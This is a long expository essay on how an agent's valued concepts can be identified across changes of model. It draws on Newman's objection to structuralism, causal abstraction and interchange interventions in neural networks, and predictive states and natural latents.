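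Suppose three dominoes stand in a row, and the first knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. If we match them in order with a teaspoon, a comet and the city of Lima, the relation "knocks over" corresponds to the set {(teaspoon, comet), (comet, Lima)}. This set has the same structure as the original relation, but the teaspoon has no effect on the comet. So "there are three things, of which the first affects the second and the second affects the third" can be false however many things there are. We don't have to rank properties by naturalness to get this result, as long as "affects" keeps its ordinary meaning.

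A relation can match causation in what would have happened, as well as in what did, and still not be causal. A set of pairs records only what happened, while a causal claim also implies, for example, that if the first domino had stayed upright, so would the second. But we can define a relation that copies this pattern too. Say that one thing *shadows* another, in any possible situation, if the first thing's domino knocks over the second thing's domino there. If the first domino had stayed upright, the teaspoon would not have shadowed the comet. Shadowing has the same structure as knocking over in every possible situation, yet it isn't a causal relation. A claim that *some* relation has a certain counterfactual pattern is therefore almost as empty as the claims Newman criticised. To say something substantial, a structural realist has to claim that causation itself, or the laws of nature, connects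 things in that pattern.

Holding the meaning of "causes" fixed restricts what can fill a role more than fixing "it is physically necessary that", the phrase Melia and Saatsi wanted to add. The landlady's theory that cheerful lodgers smile at breakfast and whistle on the stairs had a weak Ramsey sentence, because smiling could itself fill the role of cheerfulness. Suppose her theory is instead that cheerfulness *causes* both. Smiling no longer fills the role, because although it necessarily accompanies itself, it doesn't cause itself. Something else has to cause both the smiling and the whistling, but it could be a good night's sleep rather than cheerfulness.

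The causal requirement also helps the landlady with her two referees, whose reports agree 80% of the time. She couldn't tell from the statistics whether both referees respond to the candidate's mood or the second repeats what the first told him. She could find out by paying the first referee to write "cheerful" about everyone. The share of favourable second reports would rise from 50% to 80% if the second referee repeats what he hears and mishears one time in five, but it would stay at 50% if both respond to mood.

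The bribe also rules out Z′, the rival to the hidden coin Z that takes the opposite value whenever the reports differ. Once the first referee calls everyone cheerful, Z′ is 1 for 89% of candidates instead of 50%, while Z is unchanged. Tampering with an effect doesn't alter its cause, so Z′ can't be a cause of the reports. The landlady can't use bribes to find out how often each referee misjudges a candidate's mood. She would have to cheer some candidates up and see how the reports changed.

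### Structure made of laws

Russell held that people can know only the structure of the unobserved world. Ontic structural realists go further and hold that the world fundamentally consists of structure. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross take this structure to be modal, meaning it includes laws, causal powers and facts about what would happen in other circumstances. On this view, the world's own relations are the lawlike ones, so the pairing of a teaspoon with a comet isn't one of them.

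Adlam (2025), in *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism*, defends a view of this kind by appeal to recent physics. Anyone who thinks that properties exist independently of the laws has to explain what makes one property different from another. One answer is that each has a quiddity, an inner nature independent of how things behave. But if two properties with different quiddities had exactly the same effects, nobody could tell them apart. Another answer is to accept only one basic relation, usually distance in space or time, so that there are no others to distinguish it from. Adlam thinks that physics counts against treating distance as the basic relation, because in general relativity distances depend on how matter is distributed, and several approaches to quantum gravity have no spacetime at the fundamental level. She concludes that it is more promising to define all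 properties at least partly by their place in the laws.

If everything is modal at bottom, it is puzzling that the world seems full of objects with definite positions and other non-modal features. Adlam suggests an answer that draws on relational observables. Physicists use these to describe where a particle is when another part of the system, serving as the clock, has a certain reading, without assuming a time that exists apart from clocks. Adlam proposes that non-modal facts are, in a similar way, views of the modal structure from inside it. She doesn't claim that the physics is settled, and she allows that the connection between laws and properties might differ in worlds with other laws.

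On a view like this, a complete causal description would rarely fit more than one thing. Two substances that behaved alike in every possible circumstance would be one substance, and an agent couldn't prefer one to the other. But the descriptions agents use are far from complete. The landlady's account of cheerfulness, for example, lists only a few of its effects. Symmetry can also leave two candidates that fit equally well, as it did with heads and tails for the coin in the closed box.

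### What "cause" refers to

Putnam would treat "cause" as one more word to reinterpret. Lewis answers that words must actually stand in the causal relation. Most realists can give this answer, but someone who claims to know only structure can't, because for them, as Newman pointed out, any causal word is just a label for a pattern.

People can learn about causation by acting, as well as from descriptions. A child learns that pushing a domino makes it fall by pushing dominoes, and an artificial agent can likewise compare what follows its different actions. A reinterpretation of "cause" therefore has to fit the results of experiments as well as a list of sentences. But people have carried out only finitely many experiments, and a relation that matches causation in all of them could differ from it in the next, so acting narrows down what "cause" can mean but doesn't settle it.

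Lewis's appeal to causes also depended on his appeal to natural properties. He explained causation in terms of what would have happened if the cause had not occurred, and explained that partly in terms of the laws of nature, which on his view depend on natural properties. Someone who treats causation as basic avoids this dependence but leaves causation unexplained.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Putnam argued that a word such as "gold" or "water" refers to whatever stuff people were in contact with when they introduced the word, even if many of their beliefs about that stuff were false. This helps explain how chemists could revise their theory of carbon and still be talking about carbon. But it also makes it too easy for some words to refer. If "phlogiston" refers to whatever was responsible for the burning that chemists observed, it refers to oxygen.

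Psillos proposed a hybrid theory in *Scientific Realism* (1999) to avoid this result. On his account, a theoretical term comes with a core description of the properties by which its referent was supposed to produce certain phenomena. The term refers to whatever has those properties and does produce those phenomena. Phlogiston was supposed to cause burning by leaving the burning body, but nothing does that, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. The ether was supposed to carry light and to hold its energy on the way from source to receiver. The electromagnetic field does both, so Psillos concluded that "ether" had referred to the field all along.

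The core description also helps with a second difficulty, since every observation has a long chain of causes. A camera's image of a diamond depends on the diamond, the light it reflects and the voltages in the sensor. Light and voltages aren't hard and don't burn, so a core description that mentions hardness and burning picks out the diamond. But the core is hard to choose. Kyle Stanford has objected that defenders of realism tend to identify the essential parts of an old theory by looking at which parts survived. Similarly, an agent that decides which of its beliefs about diamond were essential only after it has its new model could make the old concept fit several things in that model.

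### The rock and the traffic light

Philosophers of mind ran into Newman's problem when they tried to explain what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. A simple answer is that the object's states match the computation's states and occur in the same order. Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that on this account every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the idea further back, to Ian Hinckfuss, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

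A controller cycles a traffic light through red, green and amber, one colour a minute, and a rock lies in the sun for six minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states r₁ to r₆. If "red" means r₁ or r₄, "green" means r₂ or r₅, and "amber" means r₃ or r₆, then the rock goes through red, green, amber, red, green and amber, just as the controller does.

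In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that a computation also includes what would have happened from other starting states. For example, a controller that started on amber would go to red next. The labelling of the rock covers only the six states that occurred, so it doesn't specify what the rock would have done from any other state. Chalmers saw that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it. Each dial setting produces a different, predictable series of states, and with enough settings one can label the object's states to fit any automaton that takes no input.

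He therefore turned to automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another in the way the automaton's rules require. A computer meets this condition for the program it is running, but a rock doesn't seem to, because its parts don't affect one another in anything like the right pattern.

### Swapping the parts of a computation

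Many researchers are looking for algorithms in artificial neural networks, where they can inspect and change every part. A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers that depends on the list before it. To test whether a network carries out some algorithm, researchers change the algorithm's variables, change the corresponding parts of the network, and compare the effects. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this method.

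One of their standard tests is an equality task. The network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Given a square, a square, a circle and a star, it finds that only the first pair matches and answers "no". If we replace its result for the first pair with the result from an input whose first pair doesn't match, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". If the network carries out this algorithm, moving the corresponding numbers from one run into another should change its answer in the same way. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Guessing would give about 50% in this task.

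The numbers that correspond to the algorithm's variables are seldom the values of single neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which rewrites all the numbers in a layer as a new list without losing any information. Certain entries in the new list stand for those variables. The researchers swap these entries between runs, then convert the list back.

### Any algorithm in any network

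Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The network has countably many possible inputs, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different numbers in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Transformers, the networks behind language models, almost surely have this property before training if one ignores rounding.
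3. In every layer, each possible answer has some list of numbers from which the rest of the network would produce it, without a tie. Some language models may have words that they can never produce, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
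5. The network gives the right answer to every input. Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even before anyone swapped anything.

The proof relies on how much information a single real number can hold. By the first two assumptions, ordinary inputs produce only countably many states of a layer, and different inputs produce different states. There are far more real numbers than that, so a map can give each state its own value in *every* entry of the new list. Each entry then identifies the whole input, so one can work out the value of any variable in the algorithm from that entry alone.

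A swap combines entries from different inputs, which usually produces a list that no single input would produce. The map can send this list to any unused state of the layer. By the third assumption, at least one state leads to each answer. Tiny changes to that state don't change the answer, so uncountably many states lead to each answer. The map can therefore always send the list to an unused state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

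Newman used a matching in much the same way to transfer a structure from one set of things to another, but here the causal relations are genuine. Each state of the layer would cause the output that the proof requires, in the ordinary sense of "cause". But the choice of variables is arbitrary. The particle theory had the same weakness when "contains" kept its ordinary meaning but X could be any collection of particles. Chalmers required separate parts with the right effects on one another, but suitable parts always exist if any function of a layer's state can count as a part.

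### Maps that learn the task

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from examples. They compared maps that pick out single neurons, linear maps that in effect rotate the layer's coordinates, and non-linear maps implemented as reversible neural networks.

The equality task used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained until it was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network no longer stored the two results separately there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in all three layers, so the apparent discovery about where the network stores the results disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

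The second task used Pythia, a family of fairly small language models built for research. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and mentions that Kristi gave something away. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights at every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though only the two largest sizes ever learn the task. For the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training. Before that, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task, though it was sometimes higher.

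The random networks don't meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. A network that can't do a task isn't carrying out an algorithm for it. But it preserves the information in its input, and a powerful map can apparently learn to extract the order of the names and turn it into a state that leads to the right answer. In that case, only the map has learned the task.

For one algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm solves the equality task by copying the first item and then computing the answer in a single step. The network still seemed to preserve the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced identical states. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%. A suitable map probably exists but is too complicated for a network of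 that size to learn.

Even a map that works on some inputs may fail on others. In the name task, the maps succeeded on new sentences that used familiar names, but a map trained on one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another. A variable that really recorded the order of the names would have worked for any names.

Sutter and colleagues face a dilemma. Networks may well store some information non-linearly, which a restriction to linear maps could miss, but without a restriction the method finds every algorithm in every network. They suspect that the close match between linear maps and the model's progress favours linear storage, but say they can't justify this formally.

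### Which maps to admit

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and define implementation relative to a class of admissible maps. A network can then implement an algorithm relative to all maps but not relative to linear ones. They are willing to count the unrestricted case as implementation, because any such map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they doubt that implementation in this sense explains much.

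They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the equality task. One part of the circuit records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer. No part records whether the second pair matches, but one can define "the second pair matches" as "the two recorded results agree". If all maps are allowed, the circuit therefore carries out the algorithm that checks each pair separately. But to change the first pair's result without changing the second's, an engineer would also have to rewire the part that records the final answer.

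The distinction matters for prediction. Suppose a child does the equality task with shapes and faces. If she really checks each pair and compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. Knowing that *some* map relates her brain to the algorithm gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore prefer explanations in terms of parts native to how a system works, and they suggest that linear maps may often be a reasonable approximation. They cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

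The failure with new names shows that generalisation is a better test than accuracy on familiar examples. Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they find it reassuring that the gerrymandered maps are hard to learn. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn these maps, but this was true only for the algorithm that copies the first item. For the name task, such networks learned perfect maps of untrained models.

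### Spurious features in linear maps

Linear maps aren't reliable either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that steers the output. A direction here is a weighted combination of the layer's numbers.

We could add a neuron to a language model to record whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and give it no outgoing connections, so that it affects nothing. A linear map could still combine it with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman would then turn "is" into "are", as though the model used gender to choose the verb's number.

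The researchers found such features in real models without adding any neurons. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to make gender control the verb's number. They also prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, and that a rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

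That case is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender. Addition is more worrying because researchers had proposed that models use a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so moving the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that produced such changes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. But when they removed the two directions the map relied on, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The model may have compensated for the loss, as language models sometimes do, but it doesn't appear to need that variable to add.

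One safeguard is to test the parts that an explanation leaves out. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. They used ten systems with agreed explanations and deliberately broke some of the explanations. Only causal measures reliably distinguished good explanations from broken ones, and only if they included interventions on parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't include these interventions, and it compares only final outputs, so an explanation can score perfectly despite errors in the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues' new measure passed every test, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions. But they knew the right variables for each of the ten systems in advance, and people don't know the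 right variables for a trained network.

### Changing one thing at a time

An agent that revises its model may also rearrange how it stores what it knows. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which rearrangements are harmless when a representation is already divided into blocks, one for each concept. A rearrangement is guaranteed to preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately, without losing information. It may also move a block's coordinates to new positions. A rearrangement that mixes blocks preserves some abstractions but breaks at least one.

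Suppose the landlady's program stores whether a candidate is cheerful and whether she is punctual. It then switches to storing whether *exactly one* of these is true and whether she is punctual. The new entries hold the same information, but the program has to change them differently to make the candidate gloomy. Before, it set the cheerfulness entry to "no". Now it has to copy the punctuality entry into the "exactly one" entry, because a gloomy candidate has exactly one of the two qualities if and only if she is punctual.

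The choice of blocks resembles the choice between "green" and "grue". If the program had started with "exactly one" and "punctual" as its blocks, cheerfulness would be the mixture, since a candidate is cheerful when exactly one of those two blocks is true. Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given, so their theorem can't be used to choose between the two schemes.

Causal facts can sometimes favor one scheme over the other. A gift might make a candidate cheerful without affecting her punctuality, and an alarm clock might make her punctual without affecting her mood. Each of these acts changes one entry in the first scheme, but the alarm clock changes both entries in the second. An agent with these options has a reason to prefer the first scheme, and that reason doesn't depend on the agent's language. It does depend on the agent's options. If the only way to change a candidate's punctuality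 also reversed her mood, the second scheme would be the one in which each act changes a single entry.

### Finding a valued concept by its causes

If the landlady's program has a labelled variable Z that its utility function reads, a programmer can confirm Z's role by changing it and watching which candidates the program accepts. In a trained network without labels, someone has to find the variable first, and the problem shown by Sutter and colleagues' theorem becomes a practical one. An investigator who hopes that an agent values diamond could use a sufficiently flexible map to find a "diamond" variable that appears to control the agent's choices, even if the agent has no such concept. To have much confidence in the result, the investigator would need to restrict the class of maps, check that the map works on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and find evidence that the parts left out make no difference.

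Causal role also narrows down what Z could stand for in the world more than statistics could. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, over 10⁸³ sets of people fitted the statistical role of Z. Hardly any of these sets corresponds to a condition that influences the referees, so the causal requirement rules out nearly all of them. The remaining conditions mostly form a chain in which the candidate's mood affects her manner, her manner affects the referees' impressions, their impressions affect the reports, and the reports affect Z. A change at any point in the chain can change Z.

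The program's reaction to news of tampering helps to show which of these links Z stands for. If it learns that someone bribed a referee, it disregards the report, so Z doesn't stand for the report. If it learns that a gift has cheered a candidate up, it raises its estimate of Z. A candidate who fakes cheerfulness at interviews has tampered with an earlier link, her manner. If the program lowers its estimate of Z when it learns this, it is tracking mood, and if it doesn't, it is tracking manner. But if its model can't represent a cheerful manner without a cheerful mood, it can't react to the news at all, and its present causal organisation doesn't settle which of the two it values.

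## Requiring a latent variable that every adequate model must contain

An agent that replaces its model can lose track of what it values, because the new model may contain nothing that matches the variable its values were defined on. This couldn't happen if the agent valued a variable that every good model has to contain in some form. Two constructions, predictive states and natural latents, pick out variables of roughly this kind. Each gives a unique variable, but does so by choosing one that can be worked out from the observations.

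### Grouping histories by their forecasts

Suppose the landlady has a lodger, and she writes 1 in a notebook for each night he is away and 0 for each night he is at home. Each evening, unless he is already on a trip, he tosses a coin. If it lands heads he stays at home, and if tails he leaves for exactly two nights. Part of the notebook might read 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

If the last entry is a 1, he is equally likely to be halfway through a trip or at the end of one, so the chance that he is away the next night is 3/4. The landlady can forecast better by counting the 1s since the last 0. If the count is odd, he is halfway through a trip and will certainly be away. If it is even, he is not partway through a trip, and the chance is 1/2. Nothing else in the notebook would improve her forecast.

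James Crutchfield and Karl Young made this kind of grouping into a general method in 1989. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it grew out of techniques for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same group if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future. Crutchfield and Young called the groups causal states, but Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, explain that "causal" here has only the weak sense of one kind of event regularly following another. A barometer reading can help to define such a state without causing the storm it predicts. "Predictive states" is a safer name.

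The notebook has two predictive states, "free" and "halfway". The lodger is free on two evenings out of three, so the state contains about 0.918 bits of information.

### Why the summary is unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield grouped together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. They proved that these groups, called causal states, are the smallest summary of the past that forecasts the future as well as the whole past does, and that any other summary of the same size that forecasts equally well differs only in its labels.

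All the histories in a predictive state give the same forecast, so replacing a history with its state loses no predictive information. Other summaries can also preserve all of this information, such as the exact number of nights away since the lodger was last at home. Such a summary can't group together histories from different predictive states. If it did, its forecast for that group would be an average of different forecasts, which leaves more uncertainty than knowing which forecast applies. So all histories with the same summary value belong to a single predictive state, and the value determines that state. For example, an odd number of nights means the state is "halfway".

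A variable never contains more information than another from which we can work it out, so the predictive state contains no more information than any rival from which we can work out the state. The exact count contains 2.918 bits, two more than the state. If such a rival contains no more information than the state, we can also work out the rival from the state, and the two differ only in the names of their values.

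The proof ignores histories with a total probability of zero, such as an endless series of absences with no last night at home. A landlady who starts her notebook during an absence can't tell which state the lodger is in until he has spent a night at home. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls such temporary conditions transient states. The theorem also assumes that she knows the exact probabilities, that they stay the same, and that she wants to forecast the whole future. If she cared only about the next night, a coarser grouping would sometimes be enough.

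Shalizi and Crutchfield introduce the method with an imaginary encyclopedia described by Jorge Luis Borges, which sorts animals into groups such as stray dogs and animals that belong to the Emperor. Like Lewis, they want categories that match real divisions in the world, but they test a category by whether it makes a difference to forecasts. This avoids the problem that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. If the landlady kept her notebook in a code she could always decode, the histories would fall into the same groups.

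### What predictive states omit

Predictive states leave out the anonymous gift that the landlady might send to a rejected candidate. Once nothing she will ever observe depends on whether she sent it, the histories with and without the gift belong to the same state. If she could value only predictive states, she couldn't care about the difference.

The coin in de Blanc's closed box disappears in the same way. This removes the need to choose between two equally good translations, but it also removes the difference between heads and tails that the agent cared about.

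### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents don't depend on a division into past and future. Wentworth and Lorell start with two or more observations of any kind, often from different places. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a natural latent Λ has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the observations are independent given Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

The other is redundancy, which means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that, with probability 1,

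Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can determine the temperature very precisely from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of portions that are far apart are nearly independent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is much harder. A copy of the first referee's report mediates between the landlady's two reports, and a constant is redundant because there is nothing to work out.

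Suppose that two referees each write a letter about every candidate. Both letters state the candidate's job, S. The first also contains some news about the referee who wrote it, A, and the second contains some news about the other referee, B. If S, A and B are independent, then

X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B).

We can read the job in either letter, so S is redundant. Once we know S, the first letter can vary only in A and the second only in B. A and B are independent, so S also mediates between the letters and is a natural latent. The whole first letter is a mediator too, but it isn't a natural latent, because we can't learn A from the second letter.

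### Every mediator determines the natural latent

Let M be any mediator between two observations and R any redundant variable. We can show that M determines R. Suppose that M has the value m, and let q be the probability that R then has some particular value r. Given m, the two observations are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. The probability that both equal r is therefore q × q. But the two are always equal, so this probability is also q. Hence

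q² = q,

which means that q is 0 or 1. This holds for every value r, so once we know m, we know R.

If two variables are both natural latents, each is both a mediator and redundant, so each determines the other. They are therefore isomorphic, meaning they differ only in the names of their values. Anything that makes the letters independent must contain the candidate's job in some form.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this result to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latent variables both mediate between them. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, however he has organised his model. They also prove that a mediator has this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob's latent could be a copy of X₁ or of X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy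 condition.

Bob is guaranteed to be able to calculate Alice's latent from his own, even if his model has no separate variable for what she values. Alice may not be able to calculate Bob's latent from hers, because his may contain much more information.

This is close to what the agent that wanted diamonds needed. Suppose it tests two chips from each stone, every stone is either diamond or glass, and either chip reveals which. If everything else about the chips is independent, the kind of stone is a natural latent. If the agent switches to nuclear physics, it still has to explain why chips from the same stone agree, so its new variables must determine the kind of stone, even if it has no definition of carbon.

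The new model must keep the old predictions about the chips. This requirement is plausible for a test of hardness, but less so for the experiments that made the agent change its model. The old tests also limit what the latent can distinguish. If the only test is a jeweller's thermal probe, the gemstone moissanite counts as diamond, because it conducts heat well enough to pass.

### When a natural latent exists

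*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes what a joint distribution has to look like for an exact natural latent to exist. The possible combinations of observations must fall into blocks that share no rows or columns, and the observations must be independent within each block. Here is the table for the letters if S, A and B are fair coin tosses:

| | X₂ = (0, 0) | X₂ = (0, 1) | X₂ = (1, 0) | X₂ = (1, 1) |
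|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = (0, 0) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = (0, 1) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The upper block is S = 0 and the lower block is S = 1.

The landlady's cheerful-or-gloomy reports have no such blocks, because all four combinations of reports can occur. Redundancy requires f₁(1) = f₂(1) because both reports can be 1, f₁(1) = f₂(0) because they can be (1, 0), and f₁(0) = f₂(1) because they can be (0, 1). The latent must therefore be a constant. But a constant mediates between observations only if they are already independent, and these reports agree 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. So no exact natural latent exists. The letters would no longer have an exact natural latent either if each referee had even a tiny chance of mistaking any job for any other.

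A predictive state always mediates between the past and the future, and the past determines it, so it is a natural latent between them exactly when the future determines it too. The future does determine it for the lodger who takes two-night trips, because he is halfway through a trip if the number of nights away before his next night at home is odd.

Another example is a lodger who never spends two consecutive nights away from home and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to stay in. His predictive state is whether he was away last night, and it again contains 0.918 bits. But if he is at home tonight, his whereabouts from tonight onwards don't reveal where he was last night. His past and future share only about 0.252 bits, and no exact natural latent connects them. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in general that the past and the future never share more information than the predictive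 state contains, and that the two amounts are equal exactly when the future determines the state.

### Approximate natural latents

Exact cases are rare, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. It measures each failure in bits. Let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the information that the observations still share once we know M, and let H(R | X₁) be the uncertainty about R that remains once we know X₁. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the approximate result, which we can write as

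H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

If all the terms on the right are zero, M determines R, as before.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Carol, who considers every bias equally likely, tosses it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias is M, which mediates exactly between the two batches, and R is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines R, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly because the coin may be nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell allow the same error for both batches and conclude that the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R. Counting the errors separately lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

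The majority result isn't a natural latent, because a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time nearly always give the same majority, but their batches look very different. The exact bias explains the similarity between batches, but nobody can recover it exactly from 1,000 tosses. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves some of the similarity unexplained. No amount of rounding is uniquely correct, so the approximate latent is unique only within some tolerance.

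With two referees, the landlady has no useful approximation. The hidden coin Z mediates perfectly, but each report leaves about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about it, for a total error of 1.02 bits. A copy of one report has a total error of 0.72 bits, and a constant has 0.28 bits. The constant is therefore the best function of the reports by this measure, but it gives her no information about any candidate.

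More referees would help. Suppose there are ten, with independent errors at the same rate as before, and she divides them into two groups of five. Z still mediates exactly between the groups, and each group leaves only about 0.059 bits of uncertainty about Z. Any other exact mediator then leaves at most 0.12 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about Z.

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition that allowed a natural latent to contain noise. Each observation had to be as informative about the latent as both observations together, but didn't have to determine it. Adding an irrelevant coin toss to such a latent produces another that also meets the definition, so the latent isn't unique. In 2025 they announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, so does a noiseless one with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found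 a flaw in the proof.

In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof, *Redux*, with a constant of 1,771 in place of nine. Readers soon reduced the constant to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. The result shows that a noiseless latent exists, but a constant of 96 is too large to be much help. If the noisy latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only a noiseless one with a total error of 0.96 bits, which is almost as much information as a yes-or-no concept can contain.

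### Separating what the observations share

A natural latent combines everything that the observations have in common. Suppose two letters about a candidate both state whether she is a nurse and whether she is local. The natural latent is the pair of answers. Its uniqueness doesn't extend to its parts, because we can also divide the same pair into "is a nurse" and "is either a nurse or local, but not both". An agent that cares only about nurses therefore needs something more than the natural latent to identify its concept.

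Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation supplies some of what is missing by using several latent variables and labelling each with the observations it contributes to. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) applies the theory to points that form clusters, which in turn form groups. A cluster's position contributes only to the points in that cluster, while a group's position contributes to every point in the group. Good condensations keep these variables separate and leave out unnecessary information. In a perfect condensation, each observation alone determines all the latents that contribute to it.

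Any two perfect condensations agree about each latent *combined with* the latents that contribute to all the same observations and more. Suppose a third letter states whether the candidate is a nurse but not whether she is local. "Is a nurse" then contributes to all three letters, and every perfect condensation must contain it. But condensation doesn't determine whether the variable that contributes only to the first two letters is "is local" or "is local or a nurse, but not both", since each can be worked out from the other once we know whether she is a nurse.

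Agreement is weaker still when the latents are hard to separate. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, in which someone repeatedly takes a step up or down at random. One model might record the walker's position halfway through and then halfway through each half, while another divides the walk at different points. A few nearby positions in one model nearly determine each position in the other, but the variables don't match one to one. He describes a similar difficulty in modelling the shape of a tree separately from the shapes of its branches when the two are of similar size. An agent that valued a variable in the old model could still estimate it from a few variables in the new one, but nothing in the new model would count as the same variable.

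### How the constructions avoid Newman's objection

With the cheerful-or-gloomy reports, an enormous number of sets of candidates could serve as Z. An exact natural latent removes this freedom. If both letters always include a candidate's job, and f₁ and f₂ extract it from the letters, only one set of candidates can be the nurses, because moving anyone into or out of that set would make it no longer match the letters. Predictive states are also uniquely determined, except on histories of zero probability.

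The exact natural latent is unique because we can define it with the fixed terms, as in the cases covered by Beth's theorem. If X₁ and X₂ are the agent's own sensor readings, an agent that values their exact natural latent just values certain readings. It is also unclear what the agent values if someone forges one of the letters, so that f₁(X₁) is "nurse" and f₂(X₂) is "plumber". The model gives this event probability zero, and the definition provides no way to choose between f₁ and f₂.

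However, the agent doesn't have to observe X₁ and X₂. The portions of gas in Wentworth and Lorell's example are parts of the world, and they have a temperature whether or not anybody measures it. An agent that valued a natural latent over such parts could care about things it will never see, and tampering with its sensors wouldn't satisfy it. But this works only if the agent can refer to the unobserved parts and their states. If it knows them only as whatever has a certain structure, Newman's construction applies to the parts themselves. So natural latents, like Melia and Saatsi's mixed terms, depend on a vocabulary that already applies to unobserved things.

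The names of the latent's values are a smaller problem. Isomorphism alone doesn't determine which of Bob's values corresponds to Alice's "nurse", but they can work out the match by comparing the values with letters whose words they both understand. This might not work if the words in the letters were also open to reinterpretation.

### Dividing the world into parts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations, and the natural latent depends heavily on that division. Suppose a house has two accurate thermometers in the kitchen and two in the cellar, and the two rooms' temperatures are independent. If each part contains one thermometer from each room, the natural latent is the pair of temperatures. If one part is the kitchen and the other is the cellar, the parts share no information, and the latent is a constant. If one part is a single kitchen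 thermometer and the other is everything else, the latent is the kitchen temperature.

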